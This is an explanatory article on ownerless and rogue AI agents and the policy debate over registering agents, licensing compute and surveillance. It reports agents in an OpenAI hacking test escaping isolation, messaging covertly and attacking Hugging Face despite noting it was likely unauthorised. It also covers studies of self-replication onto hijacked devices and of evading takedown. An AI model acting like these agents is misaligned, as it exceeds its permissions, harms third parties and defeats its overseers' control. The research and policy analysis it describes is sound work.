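# Rogue AI as a reason for central control over computing power, identity and AI deployment

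## What is an ownerless AI agent, and has one appeared yet?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools, accounts or money. Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the principal, and either the principal or the company running the agent can stop it. An ownerless agent would pay for its own computing, and no person or organisation could switch it off. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that one exists. People nevertheless use the possibility to argue for central control over AI, through registering agents, licensing large amounts of computing power, checking identities online and giving governments the power to shut AI systems down. Opponents worry that these measures would do little about an ownerless agent and would give a few states or companies power that nobody else could check.

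Much of the argument depends on where an agent runs. Every agent is built on a trained model, which consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power (compute) can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies.

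### Rogue agents and ownerless agents

A rogue agent acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. "Rogue" describes an agent's behaviour, while "ownerless" describes who pays for it and who can stop it, so an agent can be one without being the other. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's server against instructions, it is rogue, but the company still owns it and can turn it off. If someone deliberately released an agent with its own money and no off switch, and it supported itself lawfully, it would be ownerless but not rogue. Dean W. Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports having met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of such agents. Some see the idea as performance art, and others believe that computation alone can never be unsafe.

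Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the word "rogue" excuses companies like OpenAI by describing unexpected behaviour that nobody had restricted as disobedience. The point about blame is fair, because a company is responsible for the agents it runs, whatever they are called. But whether anybody had restricted the agents differs from case to case.

The most careful definition of an ownerless agent comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, and include the computer scientist Dawn Song. "Self-sovereign" is their term for ownerless, and they require four properties:

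- Operational independence: the agent performs tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money or compute to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence, which Ball calls distributed presence: it can move or copy itself between computing providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
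- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

The persistence condition requires only that the agent be hard for any one actor to shut down. Many hosts and governments acting together might still be able to do it.

Qu and colleagues arrange the properties in levels. At the lowest level, a sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment, and revoking them ends the agent. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. At the third, the agent sets up new copies of itself faster than others take them down, so it can survive the loss of any one copy. At the fourth, it can also rework its own code and tactics when platforms take countermeasures. Cryptocurrency matters from the second level upwards because an agent has no legal identity to open a bank account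 with, but it can control the money in a cryptocurrency wallet if it holds the cryptographic key.

An agent doesn't need to be conscious to do any of this. Qu and colleagues assume that it keeps pursuing whatever goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue. Ball adds that it may be rational for any capable agent with a long-term goal to keep its money, compute and copies of itself, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve.

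### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but did not know whose. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

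OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's full account. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, inside an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got around the isolation, left one another messages through an internal service not meant for messaging, and broke into Hugging Face looking for the answers. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but it went ahead anyway. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly reasoned that the grading software would demand more.

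*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an outside check, for which the researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a research institute that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their review put the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Six days is a short time to study an event of that size, and OpenAI could redact the report, but the main facts no longer depend only on the company's own account.

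These agents were plainly rogue but not ownerless because, as Ball explains in Hyperdimensional, their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines even while they ran commands on other companies' servers. As a last resort, somebody could have found the right computers and cut the power. The agents were trying to get test answers, and they did not try to copy their weights or find replacement compute, as would have been sensible if they were trying to survive a shutdown. Of the four properties, they showed operational independence and a good deal of adaptive capability, but OpenAI paid for everything and could stop everything, which puts them on the lowest rung of the ladder. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began halting the test runs and later quarantined the research model's weights.

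OpenAI was able to shut the agents down throughout, but for weeks it did not know that it needed to. In late May, a team there noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand what the messages meant. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and bills on AI agents followed.

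Other developers made similar disclosures. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a comparable break-in, and The Indian Express reported that Google confirmed one in September. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions.

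### Has any agent got away?

In October, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026) sorted the year's events by type in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, which separates breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside. Break-ins and break-outs had happened. Full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. At the end of November, Miner (2026) reviewed the headlines again in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* and found a containment failure at OpenAI, a misconfigured test at Anthropic, a security weakness involving a coding tool and a controlled study. None of these four cases involved an agent living off its own income outside human control.

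A few projects have some features of an ownerless agent. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents with wallets compete and reproduce. Most agents of this kind depend on a single source of money, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's rules could cut off that source.

The lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence that no large or destructive ownerless agent is operating, but much weaker evidence that no small ones are. An agent that pays its bills and causes no damage would look like any other cloud customer. Even Hugging Face, which caught its intruders in the act, could not tell where they came from.

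### Why running costs hold such agents back

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large language model needs a great deal of computation for everything it does, and somebody has to pay for the electricity and hardware. Ball calls this the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, so any other limit has to come from human institutions.

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as E[R] ≥ C. E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, say a week, and C is what it pays in the same period for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. To reproduce, an agent has to earn more than C, because each copy needs its own compute.

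Their examples give a rough idea of the margins. One agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a full week, excluding other costs. These figures come from different systems, so they can't be combined to calculate a profit, and Qu and colleagues say no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance-style projects, but agents have improved so much since then that this figure is of little use now. Competition may be a more lasting obstacle. Ball expects agents to bid down the price of online piecework until it barely covers their costs, and suspects that many would turn to crime for better margins.

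An agent could also avoid paying for compute by stealing it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A small model, with nine billion parameters, could get a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

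That extrapolates from simplified tests, but it does qualify the argument from cost. On a hijacked device, the owner pays for the electricity, and the program is limited by weak hardware instead. A program that steals its compute instead of paying for it falls outside the definition of an ownerless agent, but nobody could switch it off centrally either. Zhou and Freeman describe the likely spread as slow, with the number of copies taking days to double. Even so, at one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any.

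A model's size also limits its ability to copy itself. Cybersecurity expert Watkins says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to do so. Other experts in the article add that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract notice. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a way around the problem. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consist of a few small text files and use a model that runs elsewhere, so copying the files is enough to copy the agent. However, the agent still depends on a model provider, which charges for access and can refuse to serve the agent.

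### A lasting nuisance or a growing population

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes a more alarming scenario, in which rogue agents acquire resources, multiply and cause harm. It builds on "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term METR introduced in 2023. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of these agents. Yet METR gave low priority to a test threshold specifically for this threat and preferred to measure general autonomy and adaptation.

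In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering how an agent might obtain resources, copy model weights out, install itself on new compute and stay there. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. METR has since shifted its focus to unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. Robert Wiblin discusses its May 2026 report on whether models could start small ones. Such a deployment would be rogue but not ownerless, since the company would still own the machines.

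The milder view is that ownerless agents will be like computer viruses, which are hard to eradicate and sometimes costly, but which people learn to live with. *Personality Self-Replicators* takes roughly this view and considers an existential threat unlikely, but warns that once agents start copying themselves, evolution could quickly make the problem worse. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. UK AISI, the same British institute, says the effects could range from "a minor annoyance" to costly cyberattacks. Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), recommends making devices harder to infect while preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

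Much of the disagreement is about how well defended the world's computers are. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the safety group Palisade, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that we are quickly nearing the point where a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down. Palisade had tested whether models could replicate themselves, but Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, replies that the test environments were weakly defended and that even moderate monitoring in a real company could make the results look far less frightening. The spread of hidden agents on rented machines also depends on whether they can earn enough, through crime or honest work, to pay for new copies. Ball considers ownerless agents inevitable but admits to having little idea whether there will be few of them or a vast number.

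## Why would ownerless agents strengthen the case for central control?

Governments mostly deal with dangerous uses of technology by punishing whoever is responsible, and the prospect of punishment makes other people more careful. With an ownerless agent there might be nobody to punish. Supporters of central control conclude that governments should regulate the businesses such an agent has to buy from. Their argument goes as follows:

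- An ownerless agent has no owner to sue, fine or deter.
- Its copies can move between suppliers faster than authorities can pursue them case by case.
- Every copy still needs compute, money and accounts, and only a limited number of suppliers provide them.
- The rules should therefore fall on the suppliers.

Qu and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They expect rules tied to a particular place or company to work poorly on software that crosses borders and pays through networks open to anyone. They suggest monitoring automated compute purchases for unusual patterns, making fully automated participation more expensive, and checking whether users are human in sensitive settings.

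The conclusion also depends on how much harm the agents could do. Rules on suppliers would burden all their other customers, which is hard to justify if ownerless agents do little harm.

### Nobody to sue

The White House prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Liability may not work even when an agent has an owner. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself, and it is unclear whether a model's developer or its business customer should take the blame. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it,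 "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Congress is considering ways to close part of this gap. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers would be liable for failing to reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. In principle, Trahan's approach could give victims someone to sue even when an agent has no owner, since somebody trained the model it runs on. But that developer might be in another country, or might have published the weights years earlier. Winning the case also wouldn't stop the agent, because the developer couldn't turn it off the way a company can turn off its own agent.

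Someone also has to release an agent, and fear of liability might deter that person. Qu and colleagues doubt that it would deter everyone, because releasing an agent may be cheap and anonymous, and some people will do it out of ideology, curiosity or malice. An agent could also outlive its owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns its own server costs, runs for years after its owner's death and then harms someone.

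Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest borrowing from maritime law. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody defends it, have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. Courts could similarly seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software. A law paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), also proposes applying the law to agents directly, through duties, licences and confiscation, so that agents have incentives of their own. If agents respond to such incentives, the first premise is too strong, because the law could deter an agent without finding an owner.

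However, a ship is large and must eventually enter a port. An agent that keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet has no equivalent of a port unless exchanges and cloud companies provide one. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the options of making a human sponsor liable, requiring agents to carry insurance, or having them post collateral in advance. An ownerless agent has no sponsor. It also has little reason to buy insurance or post collateral unless suppliers refuse to serve it otherwise, so those two remedies depend on suppliers too. The European Union has withdrawn both its AI Liability Directive and a proposal for "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

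### Can takedowns keep up?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the mismatch between slow legal processes and fast-moving agents a governance failure. It proposes a system that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation in real time. This wouldn't help with an agent that has no such person or organisation behind it.

Qu and colleagues describe the race between copying and removal with a simple condition:

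λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which an agent starts new copies, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. The agent's line survives if λ_spawn is larger. Suppose the number of copies would double every three days if no one removed any. In a simple growth model, each copy then produces about 0.23 new ones a day, and the population shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than about 4.3 days. OpenAI took weeks to realise what agents on its own machines were doing, so getting a court order to remove each copy looks hopelessly slow.

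But an agent that pays for its compute can copy itself only as fast as its profits allow. If the number of copies doubled every three months, authorities would have about 130 days on average to find each one, which sounds much more manageable. The second premise therefore depends on how much agents can earn, and nobody has good figures for that.

The condition also shows how rules on suppliers might help. Refusing accounts to new copies lowers the rate at which copies appear, and reporting suspicious customers promptly raises the rate at which they disappear. Qu and colleagues say that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", but it could still end a particular line of agents. If copies disappear faster than they appear, the line eventually dies out, although someone could release another. They also warn that even a few agents could have a large effect, as early malware did.

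The third premise, dependence on suppliers, holds more strongly for compute than for money. Under a cryptocurrency network's own rules, nobody can disable a wallet, and Qu and colleagues list services that already sell access to models and cloud computing for cryptocurrency. Suppliers may also be unable to tell a rogue agent from an ordinary customer.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a general case for much stronger controls than most people would normally accept. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

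Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns. Countries also can't reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

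Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Threatening punishment wouldn't be enough, even if the police caught every bomber, because some bombers wouldn't care. A government couldn't remove the materials from circulation either. Changing people's motives would help little when one person can do so much damage. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

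That leaves stopping people before they act, which requires close surveillance of everyone. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. It would require strong global governance, since a single country that refused could leave everyone else exposed. Because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, governments would have to build the system beforehand.

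Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a bad ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether these controls would do more good than harm, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier draft, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable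 in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

An ownerless agent with a destructive goal would resemble a member of the apocalyptic residual, except that it could copy itself. But Bostrom's argument applies only if such agents could cause devastation on the scale he describes, and nothing that agents did in 2026 came close. A population of agents that funded itself through spam and fraud could do a lot of harm without justifying surveillance of everyone. Still, his point about timing is hard to dismiss, because it may be too late to build controls by the time anyone has proof that agents can cause a catastrophe.

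He also expected dramatic warning shots to increase support for drastic measures. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) reports a poll taken after the summer's rogue-AI incidents. Six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The poll can't show how much the incidents contributed to these views.

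### The non-proliferation argument

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that advanced chips are the equivalent for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

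Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They consider terrorists and small pariah states less predictable, so they want governments to limit what such actors can do. The same reasoning extends to agents, because humans could lose control if even one person released a capable agent without safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such an agent copying itself into scattered data centres, stealing cryptocurrency as North Korea has done, and blackmailing people who get in its way.

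Chips are convenient to control because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and most computing power is in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. They want sellers to obtain licences that record each advanced chip and its recipient, inspectors to look for smuggled chips, and chips to report their location and shut down if someone moves them without permission.

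Supporters of central control say a technology with dangerous uses should still spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict a technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and they think AI often favours attackers. Power grids and water systems, for example, can go years without software updates, and an attacker needs only one weakness. People who would rather make society more resilient reject this assessment and want defenders to have wide access to AI.

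Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious about licensing than the comparison with uranium suggests. They consider liability a possible alternative for AI developers' safeguards, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

The comparison works better for training a powerful model than for running one. An ownerless agent would not need to smuggle chips if it could rent time on them in a licensed data centre, where an inspector would find every chip in its recorded location. Anthropic's experiments with smart ovens and television boxes raise another difficulty. If small models on household devices could do serious damage, compute would become harder to control, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example.

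### Ball's argument against a ban

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, accepts that the threat is serious but thinks a ban would be a mistake. He argues that it wouldn't stop ownerless agents from appearing and would push law-abiding ones out of honest work and towards crime, much as the War on Drugs worsened many of the problems it was supposed to solve.

Ball wants agents to be traceable instead. Each would have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for someone, everyone it dealt with could see the connection. An ownerless agent would have an identifier too, and if it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen. Otherwise it could trade, although Ball wouldn't by default let it buy up houses and bulldoze them. He also considers blacklisting every ownerless copy of a model when one of them commits a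 crime. He expects AI agents to do most AI research soon, and the threat of blacklisting would give them a reason to make later models behave well.

The comparison with drugs holds only partly, because drug dealers still had paying customers after prohibition. An agent that loses its lawful income has to cover its running costs some other way, and if crime doesn't pay enough, it stops running. A ban would therefore push some agents into crime and bankrupt others, in unknown proportions. If lawful work pays as little as Ball expects, permission to do it is a weak reward. Even so, his system would give businesses less reason to serve agents that won't identify themselves, if honest agents can.

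Ball's plan would also involve a good deal of control. He would protect anonymous speech but not anonymous access to large-scale cloud computing, and human users would need unique identifiers as well. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he wants suppliers of powerful computing to know their customers. They want this in order to keep dangerous actors out, while he mainly wants to know which agent did what.

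### From voluntary standards to continuous monitoring

The possible controls range from guidance that anyone can ignore to constant surveillance. Each needs different assumptions about ownerless agents.

| Control | What it involves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Organisations follow guidance on testing and supervising their agents | Each agent has a responsible owner, so ownerless agents fall outside it |
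| Registration | Every agent has an identifier, linked to its principal if it has one | Courts often can't find anyone responsible, and enough suppliers will turn away unregistered agents |
| Licensing | Suppliers need permission to provide large amounts of compute and must check their customers | Agents can't do without these suppliers, and they copy themselves too fast for takedowns alone |
| Continuous monitoring | Suppliers or authorities watch computing, or people, in real time | One missed agent could cause a catastrophe, and licensing would miss some |

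Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, is guidance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes it as the world's first national framework specifically for agents. It covers limiting risks, technical controls and human accountability, and organisations remain legally responsible for their agents whether or not they follow it. That is useful for agents like OpenAI's, which always had an owner. The same paper describes ETHOS, a proposal that would go well beyond guidance by creating a global register of agents and making insurance mandatory.

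Licensing is easiest to defend for agents that need a data centre and earn enough to keep renting more computing power, because it might stop them. If an agent earns too little to copy itself quickly, ordinary takedowns may be enough, and if it can run on hijacked devices, licences for data centres won't stop it.

Monitoring can be much less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras. Qu and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could look for accounts that buy compute in unusual automated patterns. This wouldn't require watching people at home. But evidence that dangerous agents can run on household devices would weaken the case for licensing data centres. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning could take the same evidence as a reason to monitor households too.

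## How would registering AI agents work?

Agent registration means recording an AI agent and its principal so that others can trace what the agent does. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, described three measures that later proposals combine in different ways:

- Agent identifiers show that an AI agent is involved in an exchange, and sometimes which agent it is.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens, so that somebody can block or pause it.
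- Activity logs record some of what an agent receives and sends, so that investigators can work out later what went wrong.

Deployers, the companies that run agents or their underlying models as a service, can most easily identify, monitor and log agents because they already handle everything the agents send and receive. For example, a deployer can attach an identifier to a request or pause a suspicious payment. Monitoring doesn't have to leave a permanent record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete an abusive message without anyone storing the conversation.

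An identifier can also link to an "agent card", which lists details such as the agent's model, its permissions and the people responsible for it. If people complained that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could match the identifier on its transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Chan and colleagues did not call for governments to introduce these measures straight away. They worried that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about an agent will be almost the same as information about its user, and a government or deployer could abuse it. They also worried that if banks and websites accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that kept excessive logs or worked badly in the user's language. To limit the damage, they suggested starting with voluntary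 standards and asking for identifiers mainly where the risks are high, such as on scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

### From enrolment to revocation

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more concrete plan that came out of an August 2026 workshop, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators discussed how to make agents accountable. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Leo Wu works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety.

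Suppose a bakery wants an agent to order flour and rent cloud computing. The bakery would first register the agent with an independent registry, which would record the bakery as the agent's principal. The principal would have to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can sue and be sued.

The registry would then issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". As with a car's licence plate, a stranger couldn't identify the owner from it, but someone with a good reason could have the owner looked up. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website gets a different identifier for the same user. Similarly, the flour mill and the cloud company would know the bakery's agent by different identifiers, so they couldn't combine their records by matching identifiers.

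The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, which would normally list its components (its models, their test results and the company that provides the agent), the principal's identity, and what the agent may do and who authorised it. Some industries might also want a short description of what the agent is trying to achieve, for example.

When the agent places an order, the seller decides how much to check. The mill might not check who is buying a few sacks of flour. The cloud company might confirm that the identifier is real, then ask whom the agent acts for and how much it may spend before renting it a large number of AI chips. Similarly, people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

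If the agent used the rented servers to send scam messages, a victim could take the identifier to the registry. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive records and release them only through a proper legal process. Those records would lead investigators to the bakery, but they would still need logs from the deployer and the cloud company to tell whether the bakery had ordered the scam, the agent had misunderstood its instructions or a hacker had taken it over.

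The bakery could then withdraw the agent's authority, or the registry could cancel its identifier. Businesses that checked the register would refuse to deal with the agent, but only the deployer, or whoever else was running it, could turn it off. Businesses would need to hear about the cancellation quickly, since one that had checked the day before might keep serving the agent.

This design protects privacy better than Ball's plan, in which everyone who dealt with an agent could see whom it worked for. But businesses couldn't easily warn one another. If the agent cheated the mill, the cloud company wouldn't recognise it from its identifier, so any blacklist would have to go through the registry. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme wouldn't need a new law or government body, because companies could start with existing and proposed technical standards. Without a law, though, nobody would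 have to register.

### Copies, forks and mergers

Unlike people, AI agents can be cloned (copied exactly), forked (split into separate versions) or merged, and an identifier system has to handle all three. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to track each agent's ancestry and permissions. They leave open how it would do this.

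Suppose the bakery's agent has permission to spend €500 and starts 50 copies of itself to compare prices. If every copy inherits the limit, the bakery could end up with bills of €25,000, so the limit has to apply to their combined spending. If the copies share one identifier, investigators can trace any of them to the bakery but can't tell which one caused harm, and cancelling the identifier cuts off all 50. Separate identifiers would solve both problems, but the registry would have to issue them as fast as agents can copy themselves. If agents from two companies merge, it may also be unclear which company is the principal.

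Registration also requires someone to notice that a new agent exists. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one. A deployer can count the copies on its own machines, but it may not know about a copy its agent started with another provider.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the register. In the Hugging Face attack, one identifier shared by all the agents would have been enough to show that they were OpenAI's. But investigators needed records of each agent's actions to work out how the attack happened. The shared identifier would also have helped only if it had stayed attached to the agents' traffic. OpenAI could label requests that left its network, but requests the agents sent from other companies' servers might have arrived without a label.

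### What governments have proposed

Most government schemes avoid the copying problem by registering something that changes less often than a running agent. In the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, Mark Warner, a Democratic US senator from Virginia, proposed registering the providers of agents (Warner, 2026). The bill is mainly about competition, and would let people use an agent of their choice to shop or manage their accounts on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. In return, the agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Someone who ran an agent only for themselves would also count as a provider.

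Under this version, a discussion draft from June, the FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The FTC could deregister a provider whose agents broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers. Deregistering a large provider would also affect its honest users. Agents would have to keep records of their actions and show them to their users on request, but the draft appears to let users have records deleted, which a dishonest user would have good reason to do. An agent could hand its authority to another company's AI only if the user had specifically agreed and the second AI had the same duties.

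Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the same day OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle who should bear the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September with the support of several security companies. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Each organisation would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its own systems and tamper-proof logs of what they did, but there would be no central register. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards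 into how they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

An inventory could be useful even against an intruder that has never registered anywhere, because a company that knows which agents should be on its servers can investigate any others it finds. The company still wouldn't know who had sent them. Both American bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

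Estonia wants the state to keep the register. In June 2026 its prime minister said that Estonia could be the first country to create official digital identities for AI agents, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. The plan has since become more modest. An earlier version would have included companies and allowed several agents per person. Under the current plan, each person could at first register only one "agent code", which would let the authorities check whom an agent was acting for. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, now says that the codes would help people distinguish their own actions from those of a machine acting for them, but would not give agents identities of their own.

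Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete and contradictory in 11 pages of comments, and warned that adopting it unchanged could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent wouldn't make it secure. To prove its identity and sign documents, the agent would also need something about as strong as an Estonian ID card. Giving broad authority to agents with weaker protection could make the whole system less secure.

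Ansper's objection applies to other registers too. Anyone who learns an agent's code can use it. The usual solution is a digital signature. The agent, or the software running it, signs each request with a secret key, and others can verify the signature without seeing the key. But a copy of the agent that includes the key can also produce valid signatures.

Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry might show that someone had registered an agent, but not that they had approved a particular purchase. RIA's *Reason Reserve* describes a state project that is examining how a public service could verify an agent's authority. No ministry approved the draft by the October deadline, but the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November, according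 to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026).

Older registers list AI products instead of agents. Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The companies must also assess their own algorithms and display a filing number on their websites or apps. Later rules extended the requirement to generative AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register AI systems intended for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, in a mostly public database. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

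These registers show that governments can list AI companies and their products. They wouldn't help a business find out whose agent was contacting it, because they don't give identifiers to running copies.

| Scheme | What it registers | Who holds the records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
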